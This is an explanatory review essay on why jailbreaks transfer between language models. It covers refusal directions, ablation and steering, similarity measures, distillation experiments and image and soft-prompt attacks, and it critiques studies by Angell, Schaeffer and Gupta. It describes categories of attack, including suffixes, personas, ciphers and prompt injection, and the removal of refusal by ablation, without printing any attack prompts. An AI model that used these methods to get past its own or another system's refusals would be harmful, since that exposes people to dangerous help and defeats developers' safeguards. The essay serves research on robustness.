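# What the transfer of attacks between language models reveals about shared representations of refusal

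## What attack transfer and refusal directions are

Companies train chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. An adversarial prompt, better known as a jailbreak, is an input written to make a model comply anyway. Attack transfer occurs when an adversarial prompt that was made for one model (the source model), or first found to work on it, succeeds on another (the target model). Transfer is puzzling because the two models may come from different companies and differ in size, design and safety training, and the person who wrote the prompt may never have used the target.

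Many researchers take attack transfer as a clue to what the models have in common internally. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to attack AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions. The attacks that had worked on each model were then tried on all the others, and the paper interpreted their high success rates as a sign of "underlying shared vulnerabilities". That may be right, but "shared vulnerability" can mean several different things. Telling them apart requires understanding what a model computes on the way to an answer, what a refusal direction is, and how to compare two models whose internal numbers are in different coordinates.

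### From image classifiers to chatbots

Researchers first studied transfer in programs that label images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture, and that other networks often mislabelled the altered picture too. Their most informative experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images into halves, trained two networks of different shapes on one half, and trained a third, with the same shape as the first, on the other. Then they altered test images until the first network got every one wrong, and tested the other two on those images.

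The network trained on the other half of the data misclassified 5.9% of the altered images, a small increase over the 2.4% error rate caused by random noise of about the same size. Scaling up the alterations raised its error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The error rate reached 98% in the network with a different design but the same training data. Sharing data therefore mattered more here than sharing a design, but the attack still transferred between networks that had no training images in common.

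A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has n pixels, the weights have average size m, and each pixel can change by at most a tiny amount ε. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn. Because n is large, the total can change a lot even though no single pixel looks different. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave enough like linear classifiers to have the same weakness. They also argued that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a change that pushes one network towards a wrong answer will push the others that way too.

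To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues took altered images that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier had got wrong, and measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong digit. They matched 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had picked evenly among the nine wrong digits. A third type of classifier, which responds strongly only near particular points and so is much less linear, matched the deep network's mistakes 54.3% of the time. The researchers did not think linearity explained every shared mistake. The linearity explanation concerns the function a network learns, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, and does not assume that the hidden layers of two networks are alike.

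In July 2023, The New York Times reported in *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* that a team including Zico Kolter and Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University had developed attacks on open-source models and found, to their surprise, that the attacks also got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Those attacks added a long suffix to the request. An optimisation procedure chooses such suffixes for their effect rather than their meaning, so they often read as nonsense. Other types of attack wrap the request in a role or persona, or put it into a cipher, an unusual encoding or a language that is rare in the training data. These types of attack have little in common on the surface, and they may not all transfer for the same reason.

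Two related findings do not demonstrate transfer between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found "universal jailbreaks" in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but "universal" there means that one technique works across many categories of harmful request, not across many models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how GAO testers used common techniques in spring 2026 to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This shows that all four products could be broken, but not that an attack that worked on one would have worked on another, because nobody carried a fixed set of prompts from each product to the next.

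In two studies, attacks transferred better from a more resistant model to a less resistant one than in the other direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers another public competition, this one about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest entrants, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. Prompt injection is a different problem from refusal, so these numbers do not carry over, but the asymmetry seems to. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes made for a Llama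 model transferred better to a less strictly trained Qwen model than Qwen's did to Llama.

Jailbreaks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is usually another language model, and the choice of judge matters because one that only looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" will count gibberish as a success. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore sample ten answers to each prompt and have a judge score each one from 0 to 1 for how harmful and how useful it is. They call the average score the prompt's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that draws nine refusals and one complete answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1, so two studies that use different measures can report very different transfer for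 the same behaviour.

### What a model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds its result to what was already there. This running sum is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions. If x is a token's vector when it enters the layer, then

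x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of the tokens before it)

x(next) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one token's vector at a time. An activation is the vector a model has computed for a token at a given layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, chooses a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Since layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

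A model acquires its abilities in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Post-training is shorter and turns the model into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate examples of good answers and then, usually, to produce answers that score higher on some measure of preference. It learns what a bomb is mostly in pre-training, and it learns to refuse in safety training, which is part of post-training. Two companies may well pre-train on much of the same public text but post-train quite differently, so a weakness that appears in both their models could come from either phase.

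### The refusal direction

Suppose that one records a model's activations, at some chosen layer, on a batch of harmful requests and on a batch of harmless ones. Call the average over the harmful batch μ and the average over the harmless batch ν. The refusal direction is simply the difference between them:

r = μ − ν

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (10, 5) and (4, 5), and two harmless ones give (3, 1) and (5, 1). The averages are μ = (7, 5) and ν = (4, 1), so r = μ − ν = (3, 4). By Pythagoras, this arrow has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points the same way.

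The dot product measures how far an activation extends along this direction. It is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For the harmful request at (10, 5), it is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10, and for the harmless one at (3, 1), it is 2.6. Researchers often also divide this number by the length of the activation, which gives the cosine similarity. This score is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

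Ablation removes the component along r̂ and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Applying this operation to (10, 5) subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3). The new vector's dot product with r̂ is zero, and its component perpendicular to r̂ still has length 5. The same operation moves both averages, (7, 5) and (4, 1), to (2.08, −1.56). After ablation, the average harmful request and the average harmless request are at the same point, so a later layer that relied on the distance between them could no longer use it.

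Steering does the reverse by adding a multiple of r. Adding r once to the harmless request at (3, 1) gives (6, 5) and raises its extent along r̂ from 2.6 to 7.6. Adding r to the harmless average gives (7, 5), which is the harmful average.

This arithmetic does not show that a model uses the direction, since subtracting the averages of any two batches of text will produce some direction. The refusal direction became interesting because Arditi and colleagues found that, in 13 open chat models, ablating a suitably chosen r suppressed refusal of harmful requests and adding it produced refusal of harmless ones.

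The name "refusal direction" is also a little misleading. The method contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, and a chat model mostly refuses the former and answers the latter, so r may mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Ball and colleagues describe it as capturing the model's internal representation of harmfulness. Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse could be separate inside a model, and an attack might disturb only one of them.

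### How to compare two models

The arrow (3, 4) has meaning only within the model it came from. Imagine a second model that does exactly the same computation but with its coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) in the first model becomes (−b, a) in the second. Its refusal direction is (−4, 3). The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) is zero, so comparing the coordinates directly would suggest that the two models have nothing in common, even though they do the same computation. Real models can differ in this way too. Szegedy and colleagues noted, citing earlier work on word vectors, that such vectors are stable only up to a rotation of the space. Two real models may also have different numbers of coordinates.

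One remedy is an alignment map, a function fitted to map one model's activations into the other's space. A researcher runs both models on the same texts to get pairs of activations (aᵢ, bᵢ), then looks for a map W that brings each Waᵢ as close as possible to bᵢ. A good fit is weaker evidence that the two spaces are alike when W is more flexible, because a very flexible map could fit spaces that were not much alike. The Procrustes rotation is a stricter map that can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so it preserves all distances and angles. In the example above, a 90-degree rotation maps (3, 4) exactly onto (−4, 3).

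The other remedy compares which prompts are close together in each model, which requires no map between the models. Both models receive the same prompts, and for each prompt we list the k others whose activations are closest to it. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the size of the intersection of the two models' lists divided by the size of their union. If a prompt's neighbours are {1, 2, 3} in one model and {2, 3, 4} in the other, the lists share two of four distinct members, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Angell and colleagues pool the neighbour pairs of all prompts before dividing. They took the measure from work on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that models are converging on one picture of the world. Rotating a space or scaling it evenly doesn't change which prompts are nearest neighbours, so the two models don't need to share a coordinate system.

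Even a low overlap score can be well above chance. Angell et al. used 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours for each. In that setting, two unrelated models would share about one neighbour per prompt by chance, out of about 199 distinct neighbours, which gives a score of roughly 0.005. A score of 0.2 means that the models share a third of their neighbours, about 33 times as many as expected by chance.

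A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect some property, such as whether the request is harmful. If the probe works, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. The model itself may not use the information, so researchers also use ablation and steering to test whether it does.

The usual measure of how well a probe or other predictor performs is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. In transfer studies, the positive case may be a prompt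 that succeeds on the target model, and the score may be the prompt's strength on the source model. The AUROC then measures how well the source's weaknesses predict the target's, not how often attacks transfer. If only one prompt in a hundred succeeds on the target, but that prompt is the strongest on the source, the AUROC is still 1.0.

### Three claims that are easily run together

With these tools in hand, "the models share a vulnerability" comes apart into three claims.

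The weakest claim is that the models fail on the same inputs. It is about behaviour, and one can check it by running the same prompts on both models and counting how often both fail.

A stronger claim is that requests close together in one model's activation space are also close together in the other's. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures how far this holds.

The most specific claim is that the models share one refusal feature, meaning that some reasonable alignment map takes the direction that governs refusal in the source model to the direction that governs it in the target. Testing this requires mapping the source's direction into the target and checking whether ablating it there changes what the target refuses.

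Two models can fail on the same attack without arranging their inputs in the same way internally. For example, a harmful request written in cipher might succeed against both for different reasons. One model may decode the text but not represent it as harmful, while the other may represent it as harmful but answer anyway because its post-training contained no refusals in cipher. Even models that do arrange inputs similarly may not share a refusal feature. Angell and colleagues computed their overlap score on benign instructions so that refusal mechanisms would not influence it. A high score therefore indicates that two models organise ordinary requests in similar ways, but it does not show how refusal is connected to that organisation in each model.

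An attack can also fail to transfer between models that share a refusal direction. Suppose two models have exactly the same direction, but the lax one refuses when an activation's extent along it exceeds 7, and the strict one refuses when it exceeds 5. An adversarial prompt that lowers a harmful request from 10 to 6 defeats only the lax model, while one that lowers it to 4 defeats both. Every attack that works on the strict model must then work on the lax one, but many attacks that work on the lax model will fail on the strict one. The competition and the suffix experiments showed this same asymmetry.

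Representational similarity alone could not produce that pattern, because the overlap between two models is the same whichever one you start from. A shared direction with unequal thresholds could produce it, but so could differences in how well adversarial prompts disguise harmful requests. Prompts that are disguised well enough to get past a strict model will tend to get past a lax one too, even if the two models recognise and refuse harmful requests by entirely different means.

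## The view that transfer comes from shared internal representations

Two models might be vulnerable to the same attacks because their internal representations are similar. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, makes the fullest case for this view. It is the final version of the study that supplied the measures of strength and overlap described above. Its title is bolder than that of the 2025 version, which claimed only that strength and similarity "predict" transfer.

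They argue that an adversarial prompt has to succeed through the activations it produces in a model's earlier layers, because the later layers work only on those activations. The prompt might, for instance, put a harmful request in a region of activation space where the model normally puts harmless ones. If a second model arranges its inputs in nearly the same way, the same prompt should put the request in much the same region there, and the request should get through again. If this is right, attacks should transfer more readily between models whose arrangements are more alike, and making two models' arrangements more alike should increase transfer.

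Angell and colleagues think the common explanation of jailbreaks, that safety training covers too few kinds of input, is only partly right. They think the deeper flaw is in how models represent text in context, so they recommend classifiers outside the model.

### Twenty models and two million answers

The study used 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and record activations from. Seven are Llama models from Meta, seven are Gemma models from Google and six are Qwen models from Alibaba. They range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 adversarial prompts. The attacks include personas, persuasive rewording, ciphers and optimised suffixes. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, a little over two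 million in total.

Sampling ten answers per prompt was necessary because a model's answers to the same prompt vary so much. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten answers included one with the lowest possible score and one with the highest. A researcher who sampled a single answer might by chance record such a prompt as a success on one model and a failure on another, which would make the two models look less alike than they are. Even ten answers are too few to catch rare failures, as Angell said in a talk in February 2026.

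To measure similarity, the researchers ran every model on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public training set. They recorded the activation of each prompt's last token at a layer four-fifths of the way through the model and then computed the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap for every pair of models.

The study leaves out harmful prompts, which would have made its argument nearly circular. A safety-trained model tends to separate the requests it will refuse from those it will answer. Two models that refuse the same prompts would therefore have similar neighbour lists partly for that reason, and it would be no surprise if their overlap predicted which attacks they shared. Refusal plays almost no part in how a model handles an ordinary instruction, so if overlap on ordinary instructions still predicts shared weaknesses, the two models must have something more general in common. A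 positive result on harmless text is therefore stronger evidence than the same result on harmful text would be.

### How well similarity predicts transfer

Angell and colleagues counted a prompt as successful on a target model if the best of its ten answers scored at least 0.5. They then computed the AUROC for predicting this success from the prompt's strength on the source model, and averaged the two directions to get one number for each pair of models.

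The AUROC reflects how similarly two models rank the attacks, not how often attacks transfer. The distinction matters here because success rates in the study were fairly low, as Angell mentioned in the talk. Averaging the two directions also hides the asymmetry between strict and lax models. A pair with an AUROC of 0.9 in one direction and 0.7 in the other has the same average as a pair with 0.8 in both.

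No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Dissimilar pairs varied, and some had high AUROCs. Similarity therefore looks more like a sufficient condition for transfer than a necessary one, and something other than overlap on harmless text must explain why some dissimilar pairs share weaknesses.

Among models with 14 billion parameters or more, the points lie much closer to a rising line. Angell and colleagues concluded that the relationship strengthens as models grow, which would fit the Platonic representation hypothesis. In the talk, Angell was more cautious about the full sample, saying that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for whatever actually causes it.

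One reason to be cautious about the correlation is that it rests on fewer independent data points than the paper's plot shows. The plot has 380 points for 20 models because it counts every pair twice, once in each direction (20 × 19). Overlap is the same in both directions and the AUROC is an average of the two, so only 190 points are distinct. Those 190 are not independent either, because each model appears in 19 of them. One odd model, such as a very small one that writes poor answers to everything, would shift 19 points at once. The evidence is therefore closer to a sample of 20 than of 380, and a fair significance test would have to shuffle whole models rather than pairs.

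The problem is worse for the larger models. Only six of the 20 have 14 billion parameters or more: three Llamas, two Qwens and one Gemma. They form 15 pairs, and in four of them both models come from the same family. Since models from one family tend to be more similar to each other, those four points could account for much of the rising line. The claim that the relationship strengthens with scale may be true, but 15 pairs drawn from the same six models are weak evidence for it.

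The researchers also chose to measure similarity at the layer where it best predicted transfer. Any measure chosen this way will look somewhat more predictive than it would on a new set of models.

A subtler difficulty is that the benchmark mixes attacks of very unequal power. Imagine 100 persona prompts and 100 cipher prompts. On the source, every persona prompt is stronger than every cipher prompt, but the order among the persona prompts is random as far as the target is concerned. On the target, 40 of the persona prompts succeed and all the ciphers fail. A successful prompt then beats each of the 100 failed ciphers on source strength, and beats each of the 60 failed persona prompts half the time. The AUROC is

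(100 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) / 160 ≈ 0.81

Two models can have a high AUROC even if they have nothing in common except that personas work better than ciphers on both. Most models also answer milder harmful requests more readily. Effects like these could explain why some dissimilar pairs had high AUROCs. They would not by themselves explain why AUROC rises with similarity, but they make a pair's AUROC a poor guide to how specific the shared weakness is. Computing the AUROC separately within each type of attack would remove much of the problem.

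Some attacks transfer poorly even between similar models, although Angell and colleagues found no similar pairs with weak transfer overall. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found that optimised suffixes failed on many of the models they tested. Suffixes made for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not work reliably on the 13-billion-parameter version, or the other way round. These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, who did not include Llama 2 and who pooled suffixes with many other types of attack.

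### Models before and after refusal training

An audience member at Angell's talk raised a more basic objection. A Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after will represent harmless text almost identically, so their overlap on Alpaca should be close to 1. Yet the two respond completely differently to harmful requests.

This pair could well fall in the empty corner of the paper's plot, where similarity is high and transfer is weak. The model without refusal training answers nearly everything, so a prompt's strength on it depends mainly on how good an answer the model can write. That strength is a poor predictor of whether the prompt will get past the trained version's refusals. The corner may be empty because of the models the paper sampled. All 20 had gone through safety training, and no pair separated similarity on harmless text from similarity in refusal as sharply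 as this imaginary pair does.

Angell replied that similarity on harmless text is a weaker form of similarity, so finding a correlation with it is a stronger result. The questioner thought that one could still construct a counterexample, and Angell agreed. Using harmless text protects the study from circularity, but the overlap score contains almost no information about how each model connects a request to a refusal. The correlation therefore supports the narrower claim that, among models that have all learned to refuse, those with similar representations of ordinary text tend to have similar weaknesses.

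### Making one model imitate another

Similarity and transfer could be correlated because a third factor, such as common training data, produces both. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to increase similarity deliberately to see whether transfer increased too. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The student trained on the teacher's answers to harmless instructions, mixed with a smaller number of its own refusals of harmful ones. They included the refusals because training on harmless answers alone tends to destroy a model's safety training. The student never trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

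They did this with three pairs of models, each pair drawn from two different families. Overlap rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B. The two models had shared about 44 of every 100 neighbours and now shared about 59. Overlap in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These increases are considerable, because scores above 0.5 were rare anywhere in the study.

Transfer also rose. The researchers measured it by taking the prompts that were strong on the student and averaging their success on the teacher, which is closer to the everyday meaning of transfer than the AUROC. This average increased in all three pairs, whether the bar for a strong prompt was low or high. According to Angell's talk, the gains were marginal in the two pairs of smaller models and larger in the biggest pair. Attacks designed for the student also transferred better after imitation. The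 ICLR abstract says that imitation "systematically increases transfer", but three pairs with one training set-up each are limited evidence for "systematically".

This experiment is the best evidence for the representational view because it involves an intervention. The teacher did not change, so every prompt in the benchmark worked exactly as well on it after the experiment as before. The only difference was in which prompts were strong on the student.

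The transfer rate can therefore rise just because the student becomes harder to attack. Suppose prompts A, B, C and D work on the student, but only A and B also work on the teacher, so 50% of the student's weaknesses transfer. If the student then learns to resist D, two of its three remaining weaknesses transfer. The rate rises to 67%, although the student has no new weaknesses.

Something like this happened in one pair of models. Angell described a well-known persona attack that worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an average strength of almost 0.9, but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. As Qwen (the student) learned to imitate the harmless answers of Llama (the teacher), it began to refuse this attack too, and the attack's average strength fell substantially. Prompts that worked on the student but not on the teacher were therefore dropping out of the calculation, which would raise the transfer rate.

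Angell thinks a student whose representations move towards its teacher's will inherit the teacher's strengths along with its weaknesses. This reading is fair and fits the persona example well. But the student's training also included thousands of refusals, which could have made it stricter independently of the teacher. Attacks on a strict model tend to transfer better than attacks on a lax one, so the extra strictness alone might account for some of the gain.

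An audience member asked whether the student had learned its robustness from the teacher or whether any further training would have had the same side effect. Angell said he did not have enough evidence to tell. As a control, the researchers could train the same student to imitate an unrelated third model, with the same refusals mixed in, and then test how well attacks on it transfer to the original teacher. If transfer rose just as much, resemblance to the teacher would not explain the increase.

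Even if the teacher does turn out to matter, an increase in transfer after imitation would not show whether shared representations or shared behaviour causes transfer. Imitation trains the student on the teacher's outputs, so it changes what the student writes and, as a by-product, its representations.

A student model seems able to pick up its teacher's way of handling harmful requests even from answers to harmless prompts. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a teacher's refusals by steering it away from its refusal direction, collected its answers to harmless prompts, and trained students on those answers alone. They then gave the students 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. Qwen students gave unsafe answers to 6% of the prompts when their teacher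 was unaltered and 60% when it was the most heavily steered. For Llama students, the figures were 2% and 33%.

Harmless answers can apparently carry information about how readily a model refuses, even with no harmful text in the training data. But Konig and colleagues always used a teacher and a student that were versions of the same model, and they cite earlier work suggesting that the effect may fail between models with different base models. All three pairs in the ICLR study combined models from different families. Konig and colleagues' result therefore shows that the objection is a serious possibility, but not that it explains what Angell and colleagues found.

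The timing also doesn't fit a simple causal explanation, because similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off while transfer kept rising. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that it arises because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. If so, their measure is at best a rough indicator of the similarity that matters for transfer. They also computed overlap on 10,000 instructions from the same collection as the 52,000 used to train the student, so the scores may overstate how similar the two models became on unfamiliar text.

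The researchers found that imitation left similarity almost unchanged when teacher and student belonged to the same family. Such pairs offer a way to separate the two explanations. If imitation also made attacks transfer better within these pairs, the increase in measured similarity would be too small to explain the gain.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models that went through the same training can differ in which attacks work on them. Twelve of the study's models had almost the same average vulnerability to adversarial prompts, between 0.46 and 0.51 on the study's scale, so the difference does not come from some being much weaker overall.

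This finding counts against the idea that transfer depends mainly on general similarity between models. Models with identical training very probably represent ordinary text in similar ways. If they still break on different attacks, then similarity on harmless prompts leaves out much of what determines whether a particular attack will transfer.

### Why persona attacks transfer better than cipher attacks

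The last piece of evidence is that persona attacks transferred far more often than cipher attacks, which Angell and colleagues think their theory predicts. A persona attack is written in ordinary language, so it depends on how a model represents ordinary language, which is where models are most alike. A cipher attack depends on how a particular model handles strange strings of characters, and there is little reason for two models to have the same quirks.

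The contrast is some evidence for shared representations, because it would be harder to explain if all transfer came from gaps that every developer happened to leave in safety training. But there are at least two less interesting explanations for it.

One is ability, since a cipher attack produces a harmful answer only if the model can decode the request. In the talk, Angell said that a model may misunderstand a scrambled request and give a harmless, useless reply, which the judge scores as a failure. Eight of the 20 models have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and small models are likely to be bad at decoding. If a cipher attack works on a 70-billion-parameter model and fails on a 1-billion-parameter one, the reason may be that the smaller model could not read the request, not that the two models represent harm differently.

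The base rate could also explain why persona attacks transfer most. Angell said they were the most successful type of attack as well as the most transferable, and a type that succeeds often will also transfer often, even between models with nothing in common. If personas succeed on 60% of requests on every model, and successes on different models are unrelated, then 60% of the prompts that work on one model will still work on the next. For a cipher that succeeds 5% of the time, the figure will be 5%. To show that personas exploit something shared, researchers would have to find that a persona prompt's success on the source model raises its chance of success on the target above the target's usual rate, and that it does so by more than a cipher's success does, among models that can all read the cipher.

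Angell himself doubts that one mechanism explains all jailbreaks. He suggested that optimised suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, whereas persona attacks exploit the conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless, and push it towards helpfulness. If persona attacks do work this way, they might transfer without shared representations. Every major developer trains its assistants towards both goals, so an attack that sets one against the other could succeed on two models with quite different internal workings.

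## The view that transfer needs only shared input-output behaviour

If two models gave the same answer to every possible prompt, every jailbreak for one would work on the other, even if they computed their answers differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, build a general account of transfer on this observation. They classify attacks by where they enter the model. A change to the input, such as a reworded request, can transfer because both models receive the same input, but they argue that a change made directly to one model's activations transfers only if the two models' activation spaces are aligned. On this account, text jailbreaks can transfer without the shared representations that Angell and colleagues use to explain the transfer.

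### Image attacks that did not transfer

The account grew out of a puzzle about vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Altered images transfer between image classifiers, and jailbreaks transfer between language models, so there was good reason to expect that an image that jailbreaks one VLM would also jailbreak others. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looking for images that would make a VLM comply with many different harmful requests.

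Every attack image worked on the model it targeted, but almost none worked on any other model. Sharing a vision component or a language model with the target made no difference. The researchers also made images to attack groups of eight vision-language models at once. Each of these images worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

Only very closely related models shared any weakness. In one experiment, four VLMs started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image that targeted the first model raised the score for harmful and useful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the first was about 87.5%. In another experiment, the researchers made an image to attack a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. On the version trained for three passes, the score was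 about 40%, not much above the roughly 30% without an attack.

In these VLMs, a vision component turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a connector or projector converts those into vectors that the language model can take in alongside its word vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues found a possible cause of the failed transfer when they compared two VLMs that began with the same three parts. One trained the connector and the language model together, while the other trained the connector alone first. Attack images did not transfer from the first to the second at all, even when the researchers attacked eight close relatives of the second at once. They concluded that the way the connector feeds pictures into the language model is critical.

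They also offered a different explanation, that images give an attacker too much freedom. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens allows roughly 10^104 possibilities. A 512 by 512 pixel image, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, allows about 10^1,900,000. With so many possible images, optimisation may always find one that exploits the quirks of one model, or of any eight, without relying on anything the models share. This would explain why defeating eight models took no more steps than defeating one. It also fits *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which reports image attacks that do transfer and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the source model.

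### Two networks with the same function

Gupta and colleagues start from a very simple network. It turns an input x into an activation φ(x), then takes the dot product with a fixed vector w, the readout, to get one number:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The number can stand for how harmful the answer is. To build a second network, choose any invertible matrix Q, meaning a transformation that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Give the second network this activation and readout:

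φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)

w̃ = Qᵀw

Here Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped, and it has the property that (Qᵀw) · v = w · (Qv) for any vector v. The second network's output is therefore

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

The two networks have different activations but compute the same function. If an attacker replaces the input x with x′, then f̃(x′) = f(x′), so input attacks transfer perfectly between the networks for any Q.

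Now suppose that the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector δ to the activation. In the first network, the output rises by w · δ. Adding the same δ in the second network raises the output by

w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ)

The two effects are equal only if Qδ and δ have the same component along w. This holds for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which means that the two networks have the same readout.

For example, in two dimensions, let w = (1, 0), and let Q be a rotation by 90 degrees, which takes (a, b) to (−b, a). The second network's readout is then (0, −1). An input with the activation (3, 2) in the first network has the activation (2, −3) in the second, and both networks output 3. Adding δ = (1, 0) moves the first network's activation to (4, 2) and its output to 4, an effect of 1. In the second network, adding the same δ gives (3, −3), but the output is still 3, so δ has no effect.

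The effect returns if the attacker first translates δ into the second network's coordinates. Q⁻¹ takes (1, 0) to (0, −1). Adding that to (2, −3) gives (2, −4), and the output is 4, so the effect is 1 again. If Q had been a half turn instead, the untranslated δ would have lowered the second network's output by 1, making its answer less harmful.

In two dimensions, a random rotation often leaves a good part of the effect in place. In thousands of dimensions it almost never does. Suppose the attacker chooses the most effective δ of a given length, which is the one that points along w, and that Q is a rotation or reflection picked at random with all equally likely. The fraction of the effect that survives, R, then behaves like one coordinate of an arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H. R is as likely to be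 negative as positive, and its average size is approximately

√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, the width of several popular models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 0.012. A copied change keeps about 1.2% of its strength on average, and half the time it acts in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues also derive an upper bound of 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2) on the probability that the surviving fraction has magnitude at least t. For t = 0.1, the bound is below three in a billion.

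The calculation shows that identical behaviour is no reason to expect a vector copied from one model to work in another. It can't predict how well a copied vector will work between two given models, because separately trained models do not differ by a random rotation, as the researchers acknowledge, and a real language model is much more complex than a single dot product.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

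The cleanest experiment used ten image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random seed. When Gupta and colleagues altered the input image, the attack succeeded about as often on the other classifiers as on the source classifier, or slightly less often. When they altered the activations at a hidden layer instead, the attack worked on the source classifier but not on the others, whichever layer they chose. Because the classifiers were otherwise so similar, the natural explanation is that their hidden layers used different coordinate systems. The attacker's freedom to adjust many activations is a less natural explanation, because the image attacks could also adjust many pixels and still transferred.

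For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of trained vectors that replace the word vectors at a model's input and need not correspond to actual words. A soft prompt only fits a model whose word vectors have the same number of coordinates, so they sorted eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models into three groups of matching width. Prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another in its group. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from classifiers because the attack's success on the source model itself varied widely with the random seed, and a prompt's failure on other models shows little about transfer if it barely worked on its source.

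Overfitting to the source model is also a serious rival explanation in this case. A continuous prompt has many thousands of adjustable numbers, far more than a short text suffix has tokens, so it could overfit as images might.

The researchers then took 16 VLMs from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, made text suffixes against two at a time, and tested each suffix on the other 14 without an image. Even for a single suffix, success on those models ranged from 0% to 100%. Images had almost completely failed to transfer between models in the same family, but because some text suffixes did transfer, general robustness cannot be the reason.

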